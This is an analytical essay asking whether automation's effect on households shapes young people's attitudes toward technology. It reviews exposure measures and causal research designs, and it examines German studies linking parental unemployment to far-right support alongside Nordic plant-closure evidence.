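# How household exposure to automation shapes young people's political attitudes toward technology

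## The question, the measures of exposure and the research methods

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines or software. Economists have long studied how it changes the jobs and wages of the workers whose tasks it takes over, and political scientists have more recently studied how it changes their votes. Much less research examines how it affects those workers' children, or young people who trained for jobs that software has since begun to do. Researchers do not yet know whether such experiences leave people with lasting views about technology and how far governments should control it.

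Two invented households show the range of cases. In the first, the father of a fourteen-year-old girl has welded car bodies for nineteen years. The plant installs robots, his line closes, and he finds warehouse work at two thirds of his old pay. In the second, both parents have kept their jobs. Their son has just finished a business degree and is applying for junior office posts, where new graduates spend two years checking invoices and drafting routine reports before they get more responsible work. Firms in his city now use software for the routine tasks and have mostly stopped advertising the posts.

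Household exposure is the degree to which machines or software can do, or already do, the jobs of a young person's parents or the jobs the young person is heading for. It is high for both young people, but only the first household has been through displacement, the loss of a job because the work disappears, whatever the worker's conduct. The son can't lose a job he never had, so layoff statistics don't include him. His case is plausible even with industrial robots. *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022), a review of research on automation and political behavior, describes German evidence that existing workers kept their jobs when firms brought in robots, though they lost some wages, while the firms stopped hiring younger workers.

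It is tempting to go straight from these two households to a generation that wants to rein in AI. That conclusion needs six premises, and all of them have to hold:

1. Automation reaches many households with young people in them.
2. It changes the young people's politics.
3. The change is directed at technology, rather than at immigrants, trade or whoever happens to be in government.
4. The change lasts.
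5. It is common enough to mark a generation.
6. It turns into votes, and the votes into rules.

This six-premise argument is weaker than it looks. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). Any of the premises could fail. The welder's daughter might grow up to vote for the radical right, the family of parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established elites, without having any opinion about robots. The graduate might resent AI for two years, then find a good job that depends on it and forget the grievance. Or both might keep their grievance for life while most people their age benefit from the same technology and feel the opposite.

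### Attitudes toward technology and other political attitudes

For the third premise, an attitude toward technology is a view on whether a technology is good or harmful and whether the state should restrict, tax or promote it. Political scientists have mostly measured party choice, turnout and opinions on redistribution instead. Gallego and Kurer report that studies find fairly consistently that workers who lose out to new technology turn against the political status quo, and toward the radical right in particular. They call the evidence on redistribution mixed.

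Researchers cannot infer a voter's view of technology from a vote of that kind. According to research that Gallego and Kurer cite, party manifestos give technology little attention, and most parties that do mention it propose adopting it faster. A voter who wanted to slow automation would often have had no party that proposed doing so.

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports a survey that asked workers directly about technology. Those with more exposure to AI and robotics in their jobs expected new technology to affect their work more positively. But "exposure" there means contact with the new tools, not the risk of being replaced by them. The question also concerned respondents' own jobs rather than policy, and a machinist who likes working beside a robot may still want the government to tax it.

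### Four ways to measure exposure

The oldest of the standard measures scores how routine an occupation's tasks are. It is based on an observation by the economist David Autor and his coauthors that ordinary computer programs follow rules of the form "if X, then Y", so the tasks most open to computerization are those that a person could write down as such rules. They calculated each occupation's share of routine tasks from American occupational dictionaries, which list what people in each job do. Bookkeeping and assembly work score high. Gallego and Kurer still describe this as the standard measure of automation risk, but they also list its weaknesses. The dictionaries are American and seldom updated, though the same job title can mean different work in another country or decade. Law or cost may keep people doing tasks that a machine could do. The measure also suits AI badly, because AI systems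 find patterns in data instead of following written rules, and a young graduate's work drafting reports may not count as routine.

Researchers try to get around this by scoring occupations directly on what machines can do. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne produced the best-known set of scores in 2017. They used current opinion on technical feasibility to classify a sample of occupations as likely or unlikely to disappear within twenty years, then trained an algorithm on that sample to score 702 occupations. The economist Michael Webb relied on text instead of opinion, measuring how much job descriptions overlap with the wording of patents. On his scale of exposure to robots, industrial truck operators rank near the top and priests at the bottom.

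To measure exposure to AI, researchers now mostly score individual tasks and combine the scores by occupation. The dominant benchmark dates from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is in effect the average of its task scores, and later versions weight the tasks by working time.

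The 0.5 weight on tasks that would need additional software can change whether a worker counts as exposed. Suppose a junior accounts clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that would need software nobody has built yet and 30% on tasks that score 0. With the usual weight, the clerk's exposure is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55. With a weight of 0 it is 0.40, and with a weight of 1 it is 0.70. If workers count as exposed above 0.5, the choice of weight therefore determines whether every such clerk is included. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, ran this calculation for the whole American workforce. Under the 2023 benchmark, the number of workers in highly exposed occupations is 5.5 million with a weight of 0, 36.2 million with 0.5 and 74.1 million with 1. They argue that no data can settle the choice, because it depends on how much unrealized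 potential ought to count as exposure today.

Any claim that automation "reaches many households" depends on the index used to measure exposure. Mouchel and colleagues built their own index using newer models, evidence retrieved for each task and a fit to observed use of AI. The exposure score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. A paralegal's household could therefore move from moderately to highly exposed with no change in anyone's job. Different indices agree to some extent. The worker-level index in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) has a rank correlation of about 0.80 with one established measure of AI exposure, about 0.75 with several others, and only 0.31 with Webb's. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures put workers in the same order.

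There is also a gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the two in March 2026. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while recorded work use of Claude covered 33%. Their usage data come from one company's products, so the true gap is probably smaller. Mouchel and colleagues insist that exposure is not the same as displacement, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though they found tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25.

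The third common measure is the number of industrial robots per thousand workers in a region. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, collects figures by country and industry. In Sweden, for example, the number rose from about one per thousand workers in 1994 to nearly four in 2021. Because the federation does not count robots by town, researchers estimate local exposure with a shift-share measure, which multiplies each industry's national change in robot use by that industry's earlier share of local jobs and adds the results.

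A hypothetical country has two industries, car making and food processing. Over ten years, car makers nationwide add 20 robots per thousand workers, and food processors add 2. At the start, 40% of Northtown's jobs are in car making and 60% are in food processing, so its exposure is 0.40 × 20 + 0.60 × 2 = 9.2 robots per thousand workers. Southtown's shares are 10% and 90%, so its exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 2 = 3.8.

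Without a count of the robots in either town, the calculation assumes that each town's car plants automate at the national pace. It uses the old job shares because the new ones may already reflect the effect of robots. It can't separate the effect of robots from that of anything else that happened in car towns over those ten years, such as a strike, a surge of imports or a plant closure with some other cause. Gallego and Kurer warn that, because more than 70% of the tracked robots are in the automobile industry, research on robots amounts to a set of case studies of car making.

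A more basic problem for a question about households is that everyone in Northtown gets the same 9.2, including the dentist's children and the welder's. A graduate whose intended job has gone to software gets no score for it anywhere, because the measure counts only robots. An occupational score has the opposite defect, since it misses the person who would have worked at the plant and now stacks shelves. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig address this gap in *We Were the Robots* (2019) and later work with a score for each person's own vulnerability.

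The last approach is to ask people what they believe. One survey in eight countries asked workers how likely it was that a robot, software or AI would take over their job within ten years. In Britain, *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24% of workers expected to lose from AI at work and 10% expected to gain. Their answers correlated with the expert scores but also varied with education, gender, age and sector of employment. Measuring beliefs is useful because people presumably have to notice a threat before they react to it politically. It also covers people whom the older measures treat as safe. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025), for example, uses graduates' own sense of being replaceable to explain their party preference.

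A correlation between perceived job risk and hostility to AI tells us very little if the hostility shapes the perception. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may for that reason rate the danger to their own job as high. In a family, researchers must also decide whose belief to measure. A welder may know exactly why his line closed, while his daughter has only heard that the plant "went abroad".

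### Separating cause from coincidence

Raw comparisons between exposed and unexposed people can easily mislead. For example, Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, use American survey data to show that 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly at the end of 2025, against 22.5% of Republicans. But 57% of the Democratic responses came from people with a college degree, against 30% of the Republican ones, and the two groups work in different industries and occupations. The gap disappeared once Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, industry and occupation.

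Controls, however, can only account for differences that a survey has recorded. The children of welders differ from the children of dentists in many ways before automation affects their parents' jobs, and no survey covers all of them. Researchers have three main ways to address this problem.

A sibling comparison compares brothers and sisters from the same family. Say the welder also has a son, who was twenty-three and had long since left home when the line closed, while his sister still lived there through the lean years. If her politics later differ from his, their parents' schooling, religion and home town can't explain it, because the two share all of that. But siblings also differ in age and birth order, and they come of age under different governments. A family that loses an income may also go through a divorce or a move, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the effect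 of the job loss. If the news upset the older brother just as much, the comparison won't show its effect, so a null result may only mean that the job loss affected both siblings equally.

*The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates* (2022) uses differences in children's ages when their parents' exposure to technology changed to remove fixed differences between families. The outcome is income rank at ages 45 to 49, and the estimates suggest that exposure between ages 5 and 15 can bring large benefits. The paper's hypothesis is that parents who work with technology pass on interest and skills. This is a reason not to assume that household exposure must be harmful.

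An instrumental variable changes exposure and affects the outcome only through exposure. Heyman and Olsson (2022) use one to study Swedish parents and their children in *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change*, a working paper they revised in December 2025. Their sample is parents who were employed in 1990 and had children aged 7 to 15. They group the parents by whether their industry added many or few robots between 1994 and 2004, then compare the children's earnings in 2015 to 2019. Before comparing the children's earnings, they match each parent in a robot-heavy industry to one elsewhere with the same sex and education, similar age and earnings, a similar type of firm, and an occupation on the same side of the midpoint of Webb's robot scale. Matching reduces the sample from 565,297 parents to 166,758.

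Even after matching, differences in industry sales could distort the comparison. A Swedish industry may have bought robots because its sales were booming or collapsing, and those sales would affect workers' families with or without robots. Heyman and Olsson therefore predict each industry's robot adoption from the average adoption in the same industry in seven other European countries, and use only the predicted part, because Swedish sales are unlikely to explain why Italian and German factories automate.

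The method requires that foreign robot adoption track Swedish adoption, which the data can confirm, and that it affect Swedish children only through Swedish robots, which no test can establish. The second condition would fail if, for example, robots made German cars cheaper and those cars took sales from Swedish plants, because foreign robots would then hurt Swedish families through competition. Even when both conditions hold, the estimate applies to industries whose adoption follows the international trend and may not apply to others.

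The results are still fairly convincing, mainly because they differ by the parents' occupation. Among children of parents in the bottom quarter of earnings and in occupations that robots could readily take over, those whose parent's industry had automated heavily were 2.4 percentage points less likely to reach the top quarter themselves, a drop of roughly a seventh. Among children whose parents did work that robots could not easily do, heavy automation in the industry made no detectable difference. If the real cause were some general misfortune of robot-heavy industries, it should have affected those families too.

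Survey experiments are the simplest way to establish cause. The researcher randomly assigns some respondents to read, for instance, an article about automation risk, gives the others something neutral, and asks everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a difference in the answers comes from the article. Gallego and Kurer describe one such experiment in which information about automation did not change opinions on welfare, immigration or trade, and another in which it raised demand for redistribution only when it came with rhetoric presenting redistribution as the remedy for inequality. But reading for a few minutes is a poor substitute for living for years in a household short of money. A null result may mean the treatment was too weak, and a positive effect may fade within a week.

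Some researchers combine designs because each is weak where another is strong. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) used county data to find that voter turnout fell where exposure to industrial robots was higher, while import competition had no such effect although it reduced incomes by a comparable amount. Because county data can't show why the effects differed, they also ran a survey experiment on beliefs that might explain the difference.

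### The missing study

Most of the available research tests one premise at a time. Heyman and Olsson trace harm from parent to child in income, work and schooling. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* summarizes European research showing that one household member's high risk of unemployment is enough to raise support for the far right in both members. That research measures party support rather than attitudes toward technology, and it covers the risk of unemployment from any cause. In *The Decline of Routine Tasks, Education Investments, and Intergenerational Mobility*, American high school students respond to the local decline of routine work by turning from vocational courses toward college, a reaction to automation that needn't involve politics.

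Opinion surveys start with attitudes rather than exposure. For *A New Look at Families' Attitudes on AI*, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, asked 12- to 17-year-olds and parents about AI and the future. In its *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026), 38% of teenagers used AI daily or on most days, compared with 23% of parents.

Six searches in early December 2026, five of the web and one of a large preprint archive, found no study that directly links parents' exposure to automation to their children's attitudes toward technology. The searches did not cover the medical database PubMed or news archives, and they could have missed a study with an unexpected title. Still, the gap is probably real. Gallego and Kurer listed it among the field's open questions in 2022, asking what happens to middle-class children who cannot get the secure,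 mid-pay routine jobs their parents had.

A researcher would need to know the parents' occupations before the technology arrived, the child's age when it arrived, and the child's views, years later, on the technology itself. The Swedish registers supply the first two, but the third would require surveying the grown children about robots.

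## How a parent's job loss affects a child's politics

The closest substitute for that missing study is German research on unemployment rather than automation. In *Family and Politics*, Siedler (2006) asked whether young Germans whose parents had been out of work leaned further toward the far right than their peers, and he returned to the question in a journal article five years later. His research bears on the second premise, that automation in a household changes the politics of its young people, because losing a job is about the worst thing automation does to a parent. It can't settle the premise alone, because the parents in his data were out of work for all kinds of reasons, and for many in the East the reason was the collapse of a planned economy.

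### Siedler's three surveys

Siedler used three surveys and kept only native Germans aged 16 to 29. He took data from 1990 to 2004 from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. The Youth and Young Adult Longitudinal Study covered about 7,300 young people in 1991 and 1996, and the DJI Youth Survey covered about 7,000 in each of 1992 and 1997. The surveys measure parental unemployment differently. The panel includes any parent-reported spell of unemployment before the child turned 17, and 29% of its young people had lived through one. The DJI survey covers only the year when the respondent was 16, so its figure is lower, at 5%.

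He looked at whether respondents felt close to an extreme right-wing party, whether they took part in skinhead or neo-Nazi groups, where they placed themselves on a left-right scale, and how they felt about foreigners. The DJI survey has the widest range of questions. Its party question concerned the Republikaner, a far-right party that campaigned on jobs for Germans first. These are the raw percentages, before any adjustment:

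| Respondents who | East, no unemployed parent | East, unemployed parent | West, no unemployed parent | West, unemployed parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly favor the Republikaner | 2.9 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| take part in a skinhead, neo-Nazi or nationalist group | 1.4 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| place themselves at the far right of the scale | 3.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| want foreigners to go home when jobs are short | 36.0 | 47.6 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
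| accept violence to make asylum seekers leave | 5.4 | 13.8 | 2.9 | 12.3 |

Families with an unemployed parent also differ from others in schooling, occupation and where they live. After Siedler adjusted for these differences, the gap in support for the Republikaner shrank to 4.6 percentage points in the East and 6.7 in the West. In the panel, the gap was 5.4 points in the East and 2.1 in the West. Across the three surveys, 21 of his 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant link in the expected direction. Taking part in a skinhead or neo-Nazi group was 2 to 5 points more common among young people with an unemployed parent, a large difference given that only about 2% of young people took part at all.

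These results come from small numbers of people, however. The western DJI sample contains 129 people with an unemployed parent, so the 10.1% who favored the Republikaner are thirteen people. The equivalent group in the Youth and Young Adult study contains two people, and the link there runs slightly the other way. Some respondents presumably also hid their views. In the eastern DJI sample, the link between parental unemployment and party support was 6 points among people who answered with no third person in the room, but it disappeared when a third person was present.

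The link between a parent's unemployment and party support is stronger for sons than for daughters. In the DJI survey, having an unemployed parent was associated with 8 points more support for the Republikaner among eastern men and 11 among western men, compared with less than 1 point among eastern women and about 3 among western women. But western daughters of the unemployed were 16 points more likely than other western daughters to want foreigners to go home when jobs are short, while the gap for western sons was only 10 points. Perhaps the daughters picked up the same resentment but were less willing to express it by supporting a party.

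### From a correlation to a cause

An unemployed father may have disliked foreigners long before he lost his job, and his children may have learned it from him, in which case his unemployment did not cause their views. To address this problem, Siedler used the history of East Germany. The German Democratic Republic (GDR) planned its economy centrally and had almost no unemployment. After reunification in 1990, joblessness in the East climbed, reaching 20.1% by 2004. Whether a young easterner had seen a parent out of work therefore depended heavily on how much of their childhood came before reunification. Siedler used the number of childhood years in the GDR as an instrumental variable. Each extra year lowered the chance of having had an unemployed parent by about 5 to 6 percentage points. For the DJI survey, he used residence in the GDR at age 16 instead.

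With this method, parental unemployment raised participation in skinhead or neo-Nazi groups by 6 to 7 points. The estimated effect on party support is 3.4 points in the panel and 0.8 in the Youth and Young Adult study, each with a standard error (roughly, how far chance alone would typically push the estimate) of more than 5 points, so neither differs detectably from zero. In the DJI survey, the estimate is 12.1 points with one version of the instrument, which is statistically significant, and 5.9 with another, which is not. Siedler called the evidence for a causal effect convincing, but the results for party support are too weak to justify that.

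The instrument is also hard to trust, because growing up in the GDR could affect far-right views directly, through socialist schools, a one-party state and the disappearance of both. Siedler replies that surveys after 1990 found only slight differences in xenophobia between East and West. But in his own data, among young people with no unemployed parent, 36% of easterners wanted foreigners to go home when jobs were short, compared with 20% of westerners. He also tested whether different versions of the instrument gave consistent results. They did for most outcomes, but not for his strictest measure of xenophobia. Even where the versions agree, they could all be wrong, because they all rely on the same contrast between East and West.

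Siedler (2011), in *Parental unemployment and young people's extreme right-wing party affinity*, bases his causal claim on comparisons between siblings, which are better evidence because siblings share their parents' long-standing prejudices. He found that young people who had lived through parental unemployment in childhood were significantly more likely to support an extreme right-wing party than siblings who had not. The effect was particularly strong among East Germans, and stronger for sons than for daughters. In an earlier sibling comparison in the 2006 paper, the effect was 5.8 points in the East and 1.1 points in the West, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

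The effect also depended on the child's age. In the 2006 sibling comparison, a parent's unemployment when the child was 13 to 16 added 6.9 points in the East and 2.0 in the West, and the estimates for earlier childhood were smaller. A parent's current unemployment, once the child was old enough to answer the survey, made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that teenagers notice things small children can't, and that people who already have their own job and home are less affected by what happens to a parent.

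The comparison of eastern siblings still has a weakness. Because unemployment arrived with reunification, the sibling who saw a parent unemployed before turning 17 will usually have been the younger one. That sibling also spent more of their teens in the early 1990s, when crowds attacked asylum seekers in Hoyerswerda and Rostock while some bystanders clapped. Siedler adjusts for age and year of birth, but the two experiences came too close together for any adjustment to separate them fully. This may partly explain why the eastern effect is so much larger than the western one.

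### Money and schooling

If a parent's job loss does affect a child's politics, it matters how, because automation might trigger some of the mechanisms and not others. For example, a welder who takes a warehouse job at two thirds of his old pay brings home less money, but he may never spend a month unemployed.

There is very little evidence that a parent's job loss affects a child's politics through lost income. If that were the main channel, adjusting for money worries should shrink the gap, and the children of poorer families should react most. In the eastern half of the panel, Siedler's estimate falls only from 5.4 points to 4.9 after he adjusts for the young person's own unemployment, their worries about money and their parents' worries. In the West it barely moves. When he split the families by income, the largest eastern estimate was for the richest quarter, although each quarter has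 so few people that this result is mostly noise. In the 2011 article, household income did not significantly predict support for the far right. These findings don't rule money out, because worries that people report to an interviewer are a crude measure of hardship.

Studies of plant closures provide a stricter test of the material channels. Workers lose their jobs in a closure regardless of how good they are, so their children should otherwise resemble other children. Researchers can follow those children for decades in Nordic registers. None of these studies looks at politics, but they can show whether a parent's job loss harms a child's education and career enough to explain a change in politics.

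Mörk, Sjögren and Svaleryd (2019), in *Consequences of Parental Job Loss on the Family Environment*, studied 141,533 Swedish children whose mother or father worked at a plant that closed between 1995 and 2000. The parents earned less for up to ten years, more of the fathers died, and more of the mothers went to hospital with mental health problems or alcohol-related diagnoses. Yet the children were no more likely to go to hospital or to die, and a father's job loss had no effect on their schooling or early careers. Children whose mothers lost their jobs had slightly worse grades, but a similar gap existed before the closures, so the job loss probably didn't cause it.

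Finnish children fared a little worse. In *Parental Job Loss and Children's Careers*, Huttunen and Riukula (2019) studied workplace closures during the deep recession of the early 1990s. The closures cut affected families' income by about 11% in the second year after the job loss. Children who were 7 to 15 when their father lost his job earned 2.2% less at age 30 than comparable children, or 5% less if he had only basic schooling. These children did not have lower grades at 16 or commit more crime at 15 or 16, and a mother's job loss had no effect on any of the outcomes.

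Averages can hide hardship among the worst-off children, the group one might expect to turn to extreme parties. Eskelinen, Jernström and Salokangas (2025), in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Socioeconomic Disadvantage*, used closures in the same recession and followed the children to age 29. A parent's job loss made them about 1.5 percentage points more likely to have received social assistance and 0.8 points more likely to have received unemployment benefits. Sons whose fathers lost their jobs were also more likely to have spent time outside work, education and training. Among daughters, only the likelihood of receiving social assistance rose.

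These effects are too small to explain Siedler's result. Eskelinen and colleagues estimate between 8 and 15 additional disadvantaged children for every 1,000 parents who lose a job, while Siedler's eastern sibling estimate amounts to 58 additional far-right sympathizers per 1,000 young people. Even if all the additional Finnish children later supported a far-right party, they would account for at most about a quarter of the German effect. The comparison is rough, since unemployment in eastern Germany may have harmed children more than a Finnish closure did, and not all harm leads to a benefit claim. But the difference between the countries would have to be very large to close the gap.

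The timing also counts against the idea that poor schooling turned the children of the unemployed toward the far right. *When It Hurts the Most* (Bingley, Cappellari and Ovidi, 2023) found that Danish plant closures harmed children's schooling most when they happened in the first two years of life. Mathematics marks fell by 0.05 standard deviations for those children and by 0.03 for children aged 12 to 16, with no clear effect at the ages in between. (A standard deviation measures how far marks typically spread around the average, so both losses are slight.) If schooling were the cause, the link with far-right support should have been clearest among those who were infants at the time, but Siedler found it was strongest for teenagers.

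### How much the welfare state explains

Mörk and colleagues think that Swedish institutions protected the children. Unemployment insurance typically replaced 80% of lost earnings up to a ceiling, schooling and children's health care cost families little or nothing, and most households had a second earner. Danish evidence fits this explanation. Bingley and colleagues found that displaced parents there lost about 8% of their earnings, but family income after tax fell by only around 2% a year. Outcomes are often worse in countries with weaker protection. Huttunen and Riukula cite a study in which Canadian children whose fathers lost their jobs went on to earn 9% less, and Eskelinen and colleagues describe Brazilian research in which a parent's job loss led to more school dropout, crime and teenage pregnancy.

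The safety net can't be the whole explanation, though. Finland has a Nordic welfare state too, and Finnish children still lost something. A more likely explanation is that their parents were looking for work during a slump in which unemployment rose by 16 percentage points. Eskelinen and colleagues found that most of the harm from a father's job loss occurred where the local labor market was weak. The United States also doesn't fit the safety-net explanation. A very large American study that Huttunen and Riukula summarize found that parental layoffs had only a tiny effect on children's education and none on their earnings, even though the country's safety net is thin.

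Germany had unemployment insurance throughout the years Siedler studied. If the effect he found is real, it appeared despite those benefits and was strongest in the part of the country where work was hardest to find. Benefits can replace most of a father's wage without reviving hiring in his town.

### Strain at home and the sense that jobs are scarce

Researchers can easily document the strain on parents who lose a job, but they have trouble tracing its effect on the children's politics. The Swedish families went through illness and, when the mother lost her job, more separations. Siedler's findings conflict on whether family structure matters. In the 2006 paper, having lived in a non-intact family did not significantly affect which party a young person supported. In the 2011 article, growing up with a single parent strongly increased support for the far right. If the later result is right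 and job loss sometimes breaks up families, strain could explain part of the effect of a parent's job loss on a child's politics, but nobody has tested the two steps together.

Siedler favors an explanation based on scarcity. In his account, a teenager who watches a parent fail to find work concludes that there are not enough jobs, then that foreigners hold some of them, and a party that promises to put Germans first seems to be on the family's side. The largest percentage-point gap he found was for the statement that foreigners should go home when jobs are short. It was 13 points in the western DJI sample after adjustment.

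That is weaker support than it seems, because so many young people already agreed with the statement, and other outcomes rose more in proportion to their starting levels. Agreement with the statement nearly doubled among westerners with an unemployed parent, while support for the Republikaner more than quadrupled. General hostility to foreigners or to mainstream politics would produce much the same results as a specific belief about jobs.

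Children's education and career choices are better evidence that they draw conclusions about jobs. Huttunen and Riukula found that children whose father lost his job were 1.3 percentage points less likely to end up with the same level and field of education as he had, against a normal rate of 17%. Children of highly educated fathers became more likely to take public-sector work, which pays slightly less and offers longer contracts. The effect on education appeared only among children who were 16 or younger when their father lost his job and had not yet chosen what to study. They seem to have learned that their father's line of work was risky and acted on it. The welder's daughter might likewise train as a nurse, which would be a sensible response to automation and need not have anything to do with politics.

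### Attitudes taken over from parents

Children also get their politics directly from their parents, whether or not a parent loses a job. *Intergenerational Correlations of Extreme Right-Wing Party Preferences and Attitudes toward Immigration* (Avdeenko and Siedler, 2015) uses the German panel to compare the parties parents felt close to while a child was 16 or younger with the parties the child felt close to as an adult. Only 6% of all sons leaned toward a far-right party, but sons whose parents had ever done so were about 13 percentage points more likely to. For daughters, the difference was about 1 point and not statistically significant. The link for sons came entirely from their fathers.

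Worry about immigration followed a different pattern, as parents passed it on to sons and daughters almost equally. Adult sons were 28 points more likely to say they were very concerned about immigration if a parent had ever been, and adult daughters were 25 points more likely. This resembles the earlier surveys, in which daughters of the unemployed shared some of the hostility to foreigners but seldom supported the party that expressed it.

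Avdeenko and Siedler say that these are correlations. Their method can't separate what parents teach from what children inherit genetically or absorb from the neighborhood. The far-right group is also small, with 142 men and 40 women. Of the children of far-right parents, 85% never reported a far-right leaning.

As far as the panel can show, this inheritance and parental unemployment appear to influence children's politics largely independently. When the researchers adjusted for parents' years of unemployment, schooling and income, the link between parents' and children's party leanings fell only from about 6 points to 5.4 for sons and daughters together. In Siedler's 2006 figures, adjusting for whether a parent leaned toward the far right lowered the estimated effect of parental unemployment from 4.9 points to 4.4 in the East and left it unchanged in the West.

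Job loss may also change the parents' politics, which their children then adopt. For that to explain a move to the far right, the parents would have to move there themselves, and there is little evidence that they do. Upward and Wright (2024), in *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, followed British workers for up to ten years after they lost a job. These workers turned against whichever party was in government, and the change lasted, but the job loss had little effect on their support for fringe or populist parties. They were also much more opposed to the European Union than other workers, but mostly because they already had been before losing their jobs. A German study of company closures that Upward and Wright describe similarly found that support for mainstream parties fell without a matching rise in support for fringe parties.

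The children in Siedler's data may have gone further than their parents. A father who stops trusting the main parties might pass on that distrust, and his son might then choose a new party. An odd result from Avdeenko and Siedler is compatible with this. Children of parents who had leaned toward the far left were more likely to lean toward the far right, by 8 points for sons and 6 for daughters, mainly in the East. The far left and far right disagree about immigration, but both dislike globalization and the market economy. This explanation is a guess based on a small number of families, and others would fit as well.

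### Turnout when family income rises

A parent's job loss might also change whether a child votes. The best evidence comes from families that gained money. In 1993 the Great Smoky Mountains Study began following children from American Indian and other families in rural western North Carolina. Brookings' *A story from this American Indian reservation has important lessons* explains that halfway through the study, a casino opened on the Eastern Cherokee reservation. Every adult member of the tribe became eligible for a share of the profits, whether or not they had a job, while their neighbors received nothing. Because the payments had no connection with how hard people worked or how they felt about politics, the effect of income is much easier to isolate here than in most cases where income changes.

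Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, used voting records to measure how the payments affected turnout. The parents voted no more than before. The effect on the children depended on their family's initial income. In the 2018 working paper, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, the researchers reported that the payments raised later voting among those who grew up in the poorer families. Since their parents' voting didn't change, these children can't have been copying a change in their parents. Something about growing up with more money made them more likely to vote.

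If losing income has the opposite effect of gaining it, the children of poor families that lose income to automation should vote less as adults. That assumption is uncertain because the casino money came as a regular payment, without shame or a parent at home looking for work, whereas a closed production line can bring both along with a smaller paycheck. The study also covers only one community. Still, it makes the evidence that family income affects turnout stronger than the evidence that it affects far-right support.

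Regional booms are a less reliable guide because they change much more than family income. The political scientist Henning Finseraas has used the Norwegian oil boom to study whether growing up in a thriving local economy affects voting in adulthood. According to research that Huttunen and Riukula cite, young people in the areas the boom affected most were less likely to go on to higher degrees, because they could go straight to work in the industry. Schooling and income usually rise together, but here income rose while schooling fell, so a change in turnout could come from either one or from other changes in the town.

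### The second premise

It is plausible that automation changes young people's politics, but more narrowly than the original premise claims. Unemployment in the family during the teenage years probably moves a small minority of sons toward the far right, at least where work is very scarce. Even in eastern Germany, about nine in ten young people with an unemployed parent did not lean toward the far right. Lower income in a poor family probably makes the children less likely to vote. Neither finding comes from research on automation. Where robots lead to lower pay or a halt in hiring instead of unemployment, as they did in the German firms that kept their existing workers, the effect on which party a child supports could be much weaker than the one Siedler found, or absent.

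None of these researchers measured attitudes toward technology. Siedler's respondents answered questions about parties, foreigners and asylum seekers, the Cherokee study counted votes, and the plant-closure studies recorded earnings, grades and benefit claims. A young man who blames foreigners when jobs are short, and wants them to go home, may never think about machines. The evidence also covers only what happened to parents, so all of these studies would count a graduate who can't find a junior office job as unaffected.

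## Falling short of the position one's parents had

Automation can hurt a young person's prospects without anyone in the family losing a job. Suppose a business graduate's father joined an insurance company at 22, spent two years checking invoices, and now runs the department. His salary has never fallen. But the company now checks invoices with software and no longer hires anyone for that job, so the son can't start where his father did and takes a job in a shop instead.

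German firms that brought in robots closed off factory careers in a similar way, by creating fewer jobs for young entrants. This accounted for the entire loss of manufacturing jobs in *Adjusting to Robots*, an early version of Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues' *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). New service jobs offset the loss, so these young people were not necessarily unemployed. Many presumably ended up in different work from the previous generation's, and some in worse work.

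A parent's job is a child's first example of work, and Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) argue in *Disappointed Expectations* that it remains a benchmark for life. In their account, people who don't reach the position they grew up expecting blame the mainstream parties, both center-left and center-right, for the lack of opportunity.

### Measuring the shortfall

Kurer and van Staalduinen call the gap status discordance. It equals the status a person has reached minus the status predicted from their childhood, so a negative number means a shortfall. (They subtract in the opposite order in their own tables.) They measure status on a standard index from 16 to 90, which ranks occupations by the average education and income of the people in them.

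Suppose people with a childhood like the graduate's typically reach jobs that score 58, and his shop job scores 42. His status discordance is 42 − 58 = −16. A colleague who does the same work in the shop for the same pay is a cleaner's daughter, and people with her background typically reach jobs that score 36. Her status discordance is 42 − 36 = +6, so only he has fallen short.

The predictions come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, the household survey that Siedler also used. Kurer and van Staalduinen trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on its earlier waves to predict people's occupational status from their childhood circumstances. The model used the father's occupation, education and year of birth, along with the respondent's age, gender, citizenship, migration background, home region and school grades at 15. They then applied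 it to people interviewed in 2018, calculated the difference between each person's predicted and actual status, and compared that difference with how the person had voted in the 2017 federal election.

Most people ended up close to their predicted position, and shortfalls were about as common as successes. Shortfalls were more common among men, people without a degree, people who grew up in East Germany and people who had never left their home town.

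### Shortfalls and votes

One standard deviation of status discordance is 15.5 points, almost the same as the graduate's shortfall. Kurer and van Staalduinen compared people with similar education, income, age and region. Those with a shortfall of that size were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to have abstained and 2.2 points more likely to feel close to no party. They were 2.7 points less likely to have voted for a mainstream party and 1.8 points more likely to have voted for a radical one, either Die Linke on the left or the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) on the right. The differences are modest, though only about 14% of people voted for a radical party.

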